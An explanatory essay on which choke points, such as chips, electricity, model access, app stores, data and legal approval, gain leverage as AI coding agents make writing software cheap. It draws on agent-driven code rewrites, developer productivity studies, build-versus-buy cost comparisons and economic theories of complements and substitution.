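# Which choke points gain power when AI makes software cheap to build

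## What a choke point is, and what the claim about cheap software says

A choke point is something that many others need and cannot replace in time, and that one or a few holders can withhold. The term used to mean a strait or a mountain pass, but political scientists and economists now also apply it to banking networks, refined metals and machine parts. Artificial intelligence (AI) agents, programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, are making software cheaper to build. Those who control the things software still needs may earn more as a result, and perhaps gain power over the people who build it. The main candidates for choke points are chips, electricity, access to the strongest AI models, routes to users, data and legal permission.

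Suppose two people want to sell an app for renewing prescriptions. With a coding agent, they can have a working version in days, but they also depend on things they can't produce by writing more code. The agent runs on another company's model, and if the app answers patients' questions, it will call a model every time somebody uses it. That model runs on chips in a data centre. Apple or Google has to approve the app before it reaches a phone. The list of medicines a patient takes is in a clinic's database, and a licensed prescriber has to sign the prescription.

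Companies have run into two of these dependencies. In March 2026 Apple was reportedly holding back App Store updates for Replit and Vibecode, tools that let people with little programming experience build apps from a plain description. MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026) reports that Apple cited a long-standing rule against apps that run code changing how they or other apps work. The Decoder's *Apple reportedly blocks vibe-coding apps from publishing updates* reports that, under a compromise then taking shape, Replit would open previews in an outside browser and Vibecode would stop making apps for Apple devices. The telehealth company Medvi had trouble with the law. Moon, Alkire and Close list it among the firms that received warning letters from the US Food and Drug Administration. The New York Times had published an article about Medvi without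 mentioning the letter and, Futurism reported, later added an editor's note about the letter and a pending class action under California's anti-spam law. A warning letter is milder than a refusal, but the agency can follow it with legal action.

### Four tests

The definition comes apart into four tests, and a candidate has to pass all of them.

1. Many people or firms need the thing.
2. They cannot get a workable substitute in the time that matters.
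3. One holder, or a few, control it.
4. The holder can refuse it, or set the terms on which others get it.

The phrase "in the time that matters" is important. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) says that choke-point power depends not only on market share but also on the cost of switching, the time a buyer takes to qualify a new supplier, the stocks on hand, and the time it takes to build new capacity. A factory with two years' supply of a metal can keep running through a ban that would stop a competitor with two months' supply. An interview published by the Japan Economic Foundation (JEF) contrasts two cases. If Australia stopped selling coal to China, Chinese firms would be angry and pay more, but they would buy elsewhere. A global bank that loses access to dollar clearing, the system through which banks settle payments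 in dollars, has no good alternative and can no longer operate as a global bank.

The holders of a choke point are those who can refuse to supply the good, and they may not be its producers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips. The number of Chinese refineries sharing that output matters little, because one government licenses the exports. In 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States.

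A holder also needs the authority to refuse, which a central position does not guarantee. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) studied hubs, the points in a network through which much of its traffic passes. Their "chokepoint effect" is a state's capacity to limit or penalise other people's use of a hub. They compared two networks in which the United States is central. In financial messaging, which banks use to arrange transfers with one another, the United States and its allies together have the jurisdiction and institutions to cut a country off. In internet communications, the United States can oblige hub companies to hand over information, but Farrell and Newman found no domestic institution that would let it demand another state's exclusion. It could therefore watch internet traffic (the "panopticon effect") but could not shut anyone out.

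### Bottlenecks, market shares and advantages

A bottleneck is the input that currently limits output, whether or not anyone controls it. Electricity for American data centres is an example. Akimitsu reports that a typical new power plant waits about five years to connect to the grid, up from under two in 2008, but gives electricity no concentration score because the limits come from physics and slow approvals rather than any firm's market share. That reasoning may be a little too quick, since somebody runs the queue, but a queue that delays everyone is still different from someone who controls an input and can choose whom to supply. Gallium, by contrast, normally limits nothing and makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost, but a chipmaker that cannot get it cannot produce.

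Market share is also misleading, because it doesn't show whether buyers have a good substitute. China refines 79 percent of the world's cobalt, but batteries with lithium iron phosphate cathodes, which contain no cobalt, went from about 10 percent of the electric-vehicle battery market in 2020 to more than 55 percent in 2025. China also processes 90 percent of the world's rare earths, and there the substitutes are poor, because magnets made without rare earths are roughly a tenth as strong. Rare-earth processing therefore passes the test of substitutes, while cobalt refining increasingly fails it, even though China's market shares in the two are fairly similar.

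A competitive advantage gives customers a reason to prefer one supplier but leaves them free to choose another. *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) describes the construction-software company Graitec, which is betting that engineers will pay for designs they can audit well enough to sign. If the bet succeeds, Graitec will earn more than its competitors, but they can still copy the idea and engineers can still refuse the price. Apple's control over iPhone apps is different because Apple could have held back Replit's update even if Replit's product had been the best of its kind.

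### What cheap software changes

A thing can pass all four tests for reasons that have nothing to do with AI agents. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but it held that position before coding agents existed, so its power is not evidence about the effects of cheap software. For each candidate, we therefore need to ask a fifth question, which is whether cheap software strengthens the choke point, leaves it unchanged, or helps others build around it.

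Cheap software can strengthen a choke point by raising demand for what it controls. When programs cost little, people commission some that weren't worth building before, and many of these need computing power or a place in an app store. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) applies the Jevons paradox to software. According to this paradox, using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount people use. She leaves open whether demand for software will grow that much.

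Cheap software should weaken an obstacle that is made of code. Moving a company's records from one supplier's database to another's takes programming, so cheaper programming makes it cheaper to leave. But Schieferdecker sees a danger that she calls software production lock-in. A company that builds everything with one provider's agents fits its workflows, tests and stored knowledge to that provider. It may then be able to change any of its programs but not the system that produces them.

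Some choke points will hardly notice. More gallium requires recovery equipment in alumina plants, and a coding agent does not install that.

The disagreement over how easily others can build around a hub long predates AI agents. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, two theorists of international relations, expected lopsided networks to even out as others filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs reinforce themselves, at least over the short to medium term, because newcomers attach to whatever is already best connected and a challenger has to get many users to move at once. They give the example of Facebook, which held off rivals with ostensibly better or less intrusive products because nobody wanted to move alone. Cheap code would not have helped those rivals much, since they already had working products. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social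 Transformation* takes a longer view, in which export restrictions hurt at first and then drive buyers to stockpile, substitute and build parallel supply. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a factory can find a new supplier by itself, while Facebook's users have to move together. Farrell and Newman also exempt commodities with many sellers from their argument.

### From minerals to users

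The things that software needs depend on one another. Mines and refineries supply gallium, silicon, copper and rare earths. Manufacturers make logic and memory chips using specialised design software and machines like ASML's, then join them in a step called packaging. Data centres house the chips and use electricity, and the power plants and lines that supply it also need minerals. Cloud companies rent out the computing power. Model developers combine it with data and algorithms to train a model, and need more of it each time the model answers. Application builders put the model, or the code it wrote, into a product. That product reaches users through an app store, a search engine or an AI assistant, and often needs the users' own data and a regulator's permission before it is useful.

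The real supply chain has loops. Data from users goes back to improve the models, and two companies can supply each other. Microsoft, for example, has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and also offers OpenAI's models in its own products. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) tries to chart the whole network, using a language model to extract relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. Google has the most ties. The paper also scores how far upstream each organisation is, meaning roughly how much it supplies others compared with how much others supply it. The Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC scores highest and Google is not in the top six, while American federal agencies and the US military are near the bottom. The ranking is rough, because public documents leave out private deals and the search started from 36 model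 developers. The ties also don't show how hard it would be for a customer to leave a supplier.

### The claim in five premises

Candelon and colleagues state the popular version of the claim: "The value migrates to the bottleneck and settles with whoever holds it." They cite a study of more than three million postings on a freelancing platform, in which demand for translation into Western European languages fell by about 30 percent within months of ChatGPT's arrival, and demand for the most routine writing fell by half. This shows that people who sell what has become abundant lose by it, but it doesn't establish who gains. Candelon and colleagues name water in Texas as one of the scarce things, but they don't identify anyone who collects the extra money for it.

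The claim is easier to check in pieces:

1. Software is becoming cheap.
2. Something it needs stays scarce.
3. Few control that thing.
4. They can turn control into income, or into command over others.
5. Some of that control can serve safety.

Premises 2 to 4 must all be true of the same thing, so the scarcity of electricity and the concentration of the chip industry don't together make either one a choke point. The safety premise depends less on the others, since a government could use ASML's machines for leverage even if software had stayed expensive.

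The evidence on whether AI makes software cheap to build consists of trials that compare developers with and without AI tools, and the cost of finished projects, including reviewing and repairing the code.

Whether something stays scarce depends on supply, so the relevant evidence includes prices, waiting times and the years needed to add capacity. Schieferdecker makes a cautious, theoretical argument that scarcity may shift towards reliable data, computing and energy infrastructure, and the skill of verifying what agents produce. Skilled reviewers may become scarce and expensive, but they are not a choke point, because they work for many employers and nobody can withhold them all.

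Market shares and ownership records show whether a few firms or owners control a market. The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares times 10,000. On Akimitsu's figures, it is low for the use of AI models and at its maximum for ASML's machines. The result depends on how one defines the market. Akimitsu concedes that a high figure need not mean power over prices where new firms can enter easily or the buyer is strong.

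Income shows up in profit margins and in prices that rise when costs have not, but price data can miss command altogether. The evidence for command is refusals, and concessions like the ones Replit and Vibecode were preparing to make. Gallium, for example, is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a steep rise in its price would barely change the chip's cost, and China's leverage comes from being able to withhold the metal. Command is probably the hardest part of the claim to measure, because nobody has to carry out a threat that succeeds, so it may leave no evidence.

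A claim about safety needs evidence that a choke point's holder can tell dangerous uses from ordinary ones, and that the people it refuses can't get the same thing elsewhere. Akimitsu cites earlier work by Girish Sastry and colleagues, who think computing power is unusually governable because it can be detected and counted, people can be excluded from it, and few firms supply it. These properties of the hardware don't determine whether a holder would use its control for safety. The holder may have commercial reasons to keep selling, or may find that safety conditions are also a convenient way to keep a rival out.

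## How cheap software has become, and for whom

The two people with the prescription app can build a working version in days. They still have to release it, keep it running when a clinic changes its records system, and persuade somebody to use it instead of a product they already pay for. The claim that software is becoming cheap covers all four jobs, but AI agents have cut their costs very unequally. Writing code has become much cheaper and shipping a product somewhat cheaper. The evidence on whether it has become cheaper to maintain software, or to replace products that customers now buy, is thin and partly contradictory.

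### Writing code

The clearest prices come from two rewrites in 2026, in which engineers used AI agents to translate a large working program into another programming language. One of the programs was Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator (Sumner, 2026), describes moving 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner was tired of memory bugs in Bun, and Rust catches many such bugs before a program runs.

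Sumner spent about three hours settling the translation rules with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Then he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy wrote the Rust version of a file, two others looked for mistakes in it, and another applied the corrections. None of the first draft worked. The copies cleared about 16,000 errors in the same way before they could start on the failing tests. Sumner watched the output, and when a mistake recurred, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

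The model use cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At an illustrative $250,000 per engineer per year, using agents cut the cost by a factor of four or five, not counting Sumner's own pay, and the time by a factor of about 33. The time had ruled the project out, because the team could not stop fixing and improving Bun for a year. Without agents, he writes, they would have kept the old code and continued repairing it.

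Sumner is not neutral, since he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used Claude Fable 5 before its release. But Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the rewrite since June 2026. Sumner lists 19 things that the rewrite broke, all since fixed.

The task also suited agents unusually well. The old program settled almost every question about what the new one should do, and its tests, with more than a million checks, worked on both versions. People who want a program that doesn't exist yet have no old version or ready-made tests to work from. They may also lack Sumner's skill. The programmer Willison (2026) calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". They also need access to the model, and *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that US export controls had made Fable unavailable when Gergely met Sumner.

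The other rewrite was at GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot coding agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks. GitHub replaced the code piece by piece and kept releasing new versions, whereas Sumner replaced everything at once. The work took 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before accepting. That averages over 6,000 lines of finished code per pull request, a heavy load for human reviewers.

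Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines attribute the whole migration to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge. That sum leaves out the engineer's pay and the reviewers' time. Even so, Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents", which agrees with Sumner's account.

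The price of a fixed piece of work has also fallen quickly. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) looked up the cheapest way to solve at least 60 percent of the exercises in the Aider coding benchmark. It cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025.

### Shipping a product

Before a release, developers have to fit new code into the old, review it, test it and decide that it is ready. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the gain in writing code remains after these steps. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and combines their public activity with Microsoft's records of who used which Copilot tool. It distinguishes autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, from agents that edit code while the developer watches and agents that work on a task independently and return finished changes.

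In a matched event study, they paired each developer who started using a tool with another who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks and had opened a pull request on the matching date. They compared the two over about 30 weeks. The comparison data come from exactly one year earlier, because by 2025 a developer with no visible AI use might well have been using AI privately.

The table gives the average percentage change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version for others to use. For agents working alone, the figures include only what the agent produced, compared with the developer's earlier output.

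| Output | Autocomplete | Agents under supervision | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 658 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not measured |

When the effects of the tools are added together, commits rise by about 180 percent, projects by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. These totals combine different groups of people, autocomplete users from 2022 and agent users from 2025. Claude Code users made 29 percent more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex are close to zero, with wide margins of error. App stores have also been receiving more new apps, but total use of new apps has not risen.

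Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as review. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another; below one, the two are hard to swap. Suppose the supply of code multiplies by *A* while people at the next stage work no more than before. Output at that stage then multiplies by

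[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity and θ measures how strongly a stage responds to a small increase in what reaches it. The best fit to the data is σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75, which makes ρ equal to −3. *A*^ρ therefore shrinks towards zero as *A* grows, and even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only about 59 percent. After the formula is applied five times, once for each step from lines of code to releases, the gain is under 10 percent.

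Supervised agents raised releases by 20 percent, about twice that ceiling, probably because they also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. The elasticity of 0.25 should therefore not be treated as fixed. Demirer and colleagues fitted it to the 2022 autocomplete data alone, assumed it was the same at every stage, and present it as suggestive. When they used it to predict the effect of supervised agents on files, commits and pull requests, the predictions were far too low.

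The estimates of what developers did are more reliable than the model, but they are still observational. People may adopt a tool just as they get busy. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, had an effect of 23 percent, compared with 109 percent for supervised agents. Such bursts of activity could explain some of the measured gain, but probably not most of it. The researchers could not observe quality directly, and their data leave out the private software that companies write for themselves.

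The figures also leave out newcomers. The sample includes only developers with earlier commits, the estimates for releases include only those who had made a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, and tools aimed at non-programmers, such as Replit, are excluded. A nurse who publishes her first app therefore isn't counted, though people like her may gain most. Among developers who took up supervised agents, the least active quarter increased their commits by 217 percent and the most active quarter by 62 percent.

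A product that nobody has built before is a harder test than Bun. One public example is the Craft suite, an open-source project to reimplement 12 commercial programs, including Photoshop, Excel and AutoCAD. Malo and colleagues counted 11,760 commits and more than 2.6 million lines of Rust in 12 days of public history, with AI credited on at least 61 percent of the commits. Hundreds of outsiders contributed. The makers describe nine of the applications as alphas, or early test versions, and the other three as at an earlier stage. In their roadmaps, they also estimate how ready each application is for real use. The median is 50 percent, and the lowest is 38 percent, for the AutoCAD substitute.

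Craft had nearly 31,000 test functions, so a shortage of tests is not the obvious explanation. But Bun's tests came from the program it had to match, while Craft's contributors had to work out for themselves what a Photoshop user depends on. A test can only check for behaviour that somebody thought to include. Craft is also very young, and a 12-day record cannot show how long the second half will take.

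Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer advises software companies to make teams smaller and move people towards the slow stages of merging, releasing and maintaining code. That would help with releases, but part of the saving would go to the work that remains.

### Keeping it running

Forrester's *When Code Is Free, What’s Left To Sell?* describes a Hong Kong electronics firm with 70 employees whose managing director is replacing nearly all its purchased software. For the personnel system, the HR manager spent two hours explaining her work to Claude. Claude turned the conversation into a list of requirements, Codex built the system from the list, and it was working 48 hours later. The director never reads the code. He saves tens of thousands of dollars a month in licences and fees, and his staff get tools that fit the way they work.

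This is one man's account, given at a meetup, and it covers building the system better than maintaining it. Tax rules change, staff leave, and a payroll error may go unnoticed until somebody complains. Forrester, an advisory firm, warns that nobody fully understands code that nobody wrote by hand, and that its maintenance costs build up unnoticed. A small firm whose director knows every process can take that risk, but a bank would have to establish who is responsible for each program when it fails. Forrester thinks most large organisations have not done so.

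There is little research on software upkeep. Malo and colleagues cite two studies. In one, by He and colleagues, projects using the coding tool Cursor sped up at first, but their code stayed more complex, which usually makes it harder to change later. In the other, by Song and colleagues, open-source projects using an AI assistant received more contributions but needed more coordination.

Agents can also do maintenance. Since the Bun rewrite, Claude has carried out 11 rounds of security review. An automated tester also runs around the clock, feeding odd inputs to parts of the program and sending any failures to Claude, which proposes repairs for people to review. This testing had led to about 15 repairs by July 2026. Such a routine might make upkeep cheap for a team like Sumner's. We don't know whether it works for a firm with no engineers, and the rewrites are too recent to have much of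 a maintenance record.

Maintaining software also requires more reliability than writing a first draft. The research organisation METR measures how long a task an agent can finish at a given success rate, based on the hours a skilled human would need. For the strongest model in its series, released in April 2026, the figure is 17.4 hours at a 50 percent success rate, slightly beyond what METR can measure reliably, but only 3.1 hours at 80 percent. An agent that fails half the time can still be useful to someone who checks the result and tries again, but that failure rate would be unacceptable for changes to a live payroll system without good tests and a way to undo the changes.

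### Replacing something a customer buys

Malo and colleagues set out the choice between building and buying as a comparison of costs over a number of months:

- **Buying:** the price each month, plus integration with other systems, administration and the cost of being locked in.
- **Building:** writing the program, checking it and moving over to it, plus hosting and maintenance each month and the expected cost of failures.

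They add an adjustment for things that are hard to price, such as convenience, control and trust. Building makes sense when its total is lower than the total for buying, and they call the set of tasks where this is true the "software substitution frontier". A customer has to replace only the parts of a product they use, so someone who uses Photoshop only to crop pictures needs only a cropping tool. But a customer who builds alone bears the full cost, which a vendor can spread over thousands of customers.

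Even when code is cheap to write, buying software may still cost less than building it. In an invented example, a product costs $1,000 a month, or $36,000 over three years, and agents cut the cost of writing a replacement from $60,000 to $5,000. If upkeep takes one day of an engineer's time each month, at $900 a day, it adds $32,400 over the three years. The replacement then costs $37,400, slightly more than buying. Most of that is maintenance, so agents would have to reduce that cost too before building became cheaper.

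US data show no move away from buying packaged software. Malo and colleagues report that it rose from 46.3 to 49.6 percent of US software investment between 2022 and 2025, while software that firms wrote for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent. The remaining share, custom software that firms commission from outside, fell from about 39.7 to 37.1 percent, so contractors lost more share than in-house teams. But US statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so measured in-house investment wouldn't change if the same staff built twice as much with agents.

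In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, which collected 1,719 responses in May and June 2026, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because coding agents let its own staff build what it needed. That is a large share, but the skipped purchase could have been as small as a $20 plug-in. In the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 18.6 percent of those who build software in-house said they were replacing a paid vendor. Far more were writing small scripts (77.3 percent) or internal tools for their team (63.0 percent). Much of the new software seems to do jobs that nobody would have bought a product for.

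The surveys and the national data can both be right. A firm may skip one purchase and spend more on others, and the national series ends in 2025, before the McKinsey survey. A vendor may also face pressure to lower its prices before it loses a sale, because a customer who could credibly build a replacement can ask for a discount.

Share prices moved before the spending data did. In early February 2026 Anthropic released a legal plug-in for Claude Cowork, one of its agent products. According to SiliconANGLE's *The SaaSpocalypse mispricing* (2026), shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which both own legal databases, fell 16 and 13 percent, and LegalZoom fell 20 percent, in a software selloff of $285 billion. Share prices reflect expected profits, so the falls are evidence that investors expected customers to replace these companies' products. They don't show that customers had begun to leave,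 or how long the fear lasted.

SiliconANGLE argues that the market had treated very different companies alike, even though a firm that holds decades of its customers' records is harder to replace than one that adds a few screens and steps to somebody else's AI model. Employment figures don't show a collapse either. US software publishers had 652,900 employees in August 2026, less than 2 percent below their 2022 peak. But firms can lose pricing power long before they cut staff, so these figures offer their shareholders little reassurance.

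### Which software is cheap today

Software is cheap today when someone can state exactly what it should do, check the result easily, and tolerate an occasional failure. This includes scripts, internal tools and narrow utilities. It also includes translations of programs that already have thorough tests, although these are cheap only compared with a team of engineers. Malo and colleagues chose 12 commercial products and searched for open-source alternatives. For Screen Studio, which records a computer's screen, all six candidates appeared after February 2025, when coding agents began to spread. For QuillBot, which rephrases text, they found no new alternatives, perhaps because people now ask a general assistant to do it.

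Software remains expensive where much of its value comes from knowledge, trust or other users. Forrester's example is Workday, a personnel system whose rules satisfy auditors in 30 jurisdictions. An AI agent could write code for those rules in a weekend, but somebody would still have to know the rules and convince the auditors. Popular products can also survive a good free rival. Bruno, an open-source tool for testing connections between programs, competes with the commercial product Postman. On one distribution service for Mac software, Bruno has reached 54 percent as many installations as Postman, but Postman's installations have grown too.

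All these measurements lag behind the technology. The agent users in the GitHub study adopted their tools by December 2025, and METR's series stops at models from April 2026, before the public release of the model that Sumner used. Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to the leading models of 2023 and 2024, and it underestimated all eight later models, which typically managed tasks 3.6 times as long as predicted. The figures for writing code are therefore probably too low. The error is harder to estimate for releases and replacements, because a pull request that a better model writes in minutes can still wait a week for someone to approve it.

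## When cheaper software makes something else more valuable

If slow approvals hold up a company's releases, it will pay for more review before it pays for more code. Code and review are complements, meaning that people use them together, so a fall in the price of one can raise demand for the other. But reviewers' pay may hardly rise if thousands of people can learn the job quickly. Cheap software enriches the holder of something else only if demand for that thing rises and its supply is slow to increase.

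### Who profits from an invention

Economists and business writers studied this problem long before coding agents existed. In *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, Teece (1986) tried to explain why inventors often earn less than their imitators. Part of his answer is appropriability, roughly how well an inventor can stop others from copying. The rest is complementary assets, such as factories, distributors and repair services, which turn an invention into something customers can buy and use.

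Teece sorts these assets by how closely they are tied to the invention. A generic asset, such as most of the equipment in a running-shoe factory, needs no tailoring. A specialised asset either depends on the invention or is depended on by it, while a cospecialised asset and the invention depend on each other. For example, Mazda's rotary engine needed workshops that could repair it, and those workshops needed customers with rotary engines. When copying is easy, the owners of specialised and cospecialised assets are in a strong position. With an airtight monopoly, which is rare, they could in principle take all the profit.

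The main example in Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* is the CT scanner. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British electronics and record company EMI, developed the machine, which produced cross-sectional images of the body. EMI brought it to the United States in 1973. The scanner was far more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so buyers needed training, support and servicing. EMI could not provide these and was slow to recognise their importance. Patents gave limited protection, and competitors could take a scanner apart and copy its essential features. Two competitors, General Electric and Technicare, already sold and serviced medical equipment. General Electric began taking orders in 1976, and by 1978 EMI had lost the lead. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize in October 1979, and the collapse of the scanner business drove EMI into a takeover that year.

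Besides copying, EMI faced a severely reduced market after the US government began in 1977 to require approval for expensive purchases such as scanners. Teece thinks EMI could probably have found a partner such as Siemens, so EMI's rivals didn't hold a choke point. The case supports the weaker claim that profit tends to go to whoever can deliver and support a product when rivals can copy it.

Coding agents make many programs easier to copy, so Teece's argument should apply to more of the software industry. In *Going Headless?*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) apply it to firms that sell AI products for fields such as law and accounting. They expect lasting profits to come from cospecialised assets, including a licensed professional's signature, records that can justify a conclusion to a court, and the databases that organisations treat as authoritative. They class computing power as generic, because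 anyone can rent it.

That classification fits Teece's definition, since the same chips can serve an accountant or a hospital. But Teece assumed that firms could easily add generic assets if they ran short. General-purpose chips are made in specialised factories that take years to build, so an asset can be generic for its users and still scarce.

### Making the other product cheap

A company can also cause the price drop that benefits it. Programmer Joel Spolsky's *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002) starts from the textbook rule that demand for a product rises when its complements get cheaper. In his example, a small-town restaurant offers two dinners for the price of one on Valentine's Day, and the local babysitters can double their rates because the town can't produce more babysitters by that evening.

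Spolsky's advice follows from the rule: "Smart companies try to commoditize their products’ complements." Microsoft deliberately gave IBM a non-exclusive licence to its operating system, so it could also sell the system to Compaq and hundreds of other manufacturers. Competition among them made personal computers cheap, which increased demand for the operating system they all needed. A company that sells access to AI models or rents out computing power has a similar reason to make software cheap, because each new program may increase demand for those services.

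Spolsky did not expect hardware companies to succeed at this. He could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell and it would work, but people who knew Microsoft Office would not switch to StarOffice even when it was free. Agents have weakened part of that argument by making substitutes much cheaper to write, but they have done less to change users' habits. Spolsky also counted the time needed to install a program, retrain staff and convert old files as part of its price. By that measure, the price of software has fallen much less than the cost of writing code, so its complements gain less too.

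Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business professor, argued in a 2004 talk that companies earn high profits by improving whatever is not yet good enough for customers (transcribed in Asymco's *Ten years ago*, 2014). Early computers were too slow and unreliable, so the profits went to the company that could design a whole machine to work as one system. IBM had about 70 percent of the market and 95 percent of the profits. Once computers were good enough for most buyers, manufacturers could assemble them from standard parts and copy a rival's design by ordering the same parts. Performance then depended on the processor and the operating system, both of which IBM had outsourced for its personal computer. *Skate to Where the Money Will Be*, by Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden, recounts how Intel and Microsoft went on to capture most of the industry's profits.

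Christensen generalised this into a rule that when one layer of an industry becomes a commodity, the next layer stops being one. The rule is much easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. At the talk he argued that Red Hat, which sells a version of the free operating system Linux, earned its money from software that kept the system running. Tim O'Reilly, a publisher in the audience, disagreed, saying that Red Hat's skill lay in assembling the pieces. Christensen also forecast that mobile phones would become standardised and that suppliers of chips and operating systems would take the profits. Three years later Apple released the iPhone, which combined Apple's own hardware and operating system and became one of the most profitable products ever sold.

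### How easily one input replaces another

None of these accounts says how large the gain to the other input should be. Economists estimate it with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Let *S* be the amount of software a firm uses and *F* the amount of some other input, such as computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which the firm raises *S*/*F* when the price of software relative to the other input falls by 1 percent. If σ is the same at all quantities, then

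*p*_S / *p*_F = *k*(*S*/*F*)^(−1/σ),

where *p*_S and *p*_F are the two prices and *k* is a constant. A firm that minimises its costs buys inputs until this price ratio equals the ratio of their marginal products, which are the amounts of output gained from a little more of each. One function has marginal products in that ratio and also doubles output when both inputs double:

*Y* = [*aS*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*F*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

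To check it, differentiate *Y* with respect to each input and divide. The result is *a*/(1 − *a*) times (*S*/*F*)^(ρ − 1), and ρ − 1 equals −1/σ. Multiplying each marginal product by the quantity used gives the other input's share of total cost:

(1 − *a*)*F*^ρ / [*aS*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*F*^ρ].

Suppose the two inputs start with equal shares, so that *a* is one half and *S* and *F* are both 1. Software then rises tenfold while the other input stays fixed. The last column of the table gives the other input's total income, in units of output, as a multiple of its starting level.

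| Elasticity σ | Other input's share of cost | Output | Other input's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 1.26 times | 2.52 times |
| 0.5 | 91% | 1.82 times | 3.31 times |
| 1 | 50% | 3.16 times | 3.16 times |
| 2 | 24% | 4.33 times | 2.08 times |

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, an extra unit of software is worth almost nothing, and almost all the income goes to the other input. But that input gains little, because even unlimited software would raise output by only about 26 percent. At 0.5, the two inputs are still hard to swap, and output could at most double. At 2, firms replace the scarce input with abundant software, and the scarce input's share of income falls by half.

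At an elasticity of 2, the scarce input's share of output falls from half to a quarter, but its owner still earns twice as much as before because output quadruples. However, the table measures income in units of output. A firm that produces four times as many apps may have to sell them for less, and the owner's income in money would then rise by less or even fall.

The elasticity also differs between pairs of inputs. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 is for code and the human work of turning it into releases, so we can't assume it holds for chips, data or a place in an app store.

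Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. He calculates that infinite software would make the United States only about 2 percent richer, because software is about 2 percent of GDP and every other task would still need doing. The formula above gives the same 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. Jones calls the remaining tasks weak links and expects them to earn high returns. Computers have followed this pattern. People now carry about 100 million times as many transistors in their pockets as in the early 1970s, but falling prices have kept computing at only a few percent of GDP.

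Jones may be underestimating how far people will rearrange their work. The model behind his forecasts, by Jones and Tonetti, has an elasticity below one and makes every task essential. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, objects that this fixes in advance the set of tasks that production requires, and expects much faster growth because AI will be more general than earlier machines. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to this disagreement over weak links. The disagreement also matters for choke points, because if a clinic can redesign its service to do without a certain input, the holder of that input loses both the high return and the power to refuse.

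Jones notes that radiologists are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Reading scans was only part of their job, and the other parts remained scarce. Radiologists, like code reviewers, can be scarce and well paid without forming a choke point.

### Total spending on software

The table treats the extra software as free to supply. Real software uses up resources, and buyers may order much more of it when its price falls. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy where how buyers respond determines who gains. People consume an automated good, a good in fixed supply, such as land in a favoured location, and a general resource that stands for everything else. Prices are in units of the general resource, which producers also use to make the automated good.

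Scarcity rent is the income an owner earns because supply cannot expand. In Song's model, the rent on the fixed good is

(β/γ)(*M* − *qX*).

*M* is the total amount of the general resource, *q* is the price of one unit of the automated good and *X* is the quantity people buy, so *qX* is total spending on the automated good. β and γ measure how strongly people want the fixed good and the general resource, respectively. Under the preferences Song assumes, people always spend β/γ times as much on the fixed good as on the general resource. Producers use *qX* of the general resource, leaving *M* − *qX* for people to consume.

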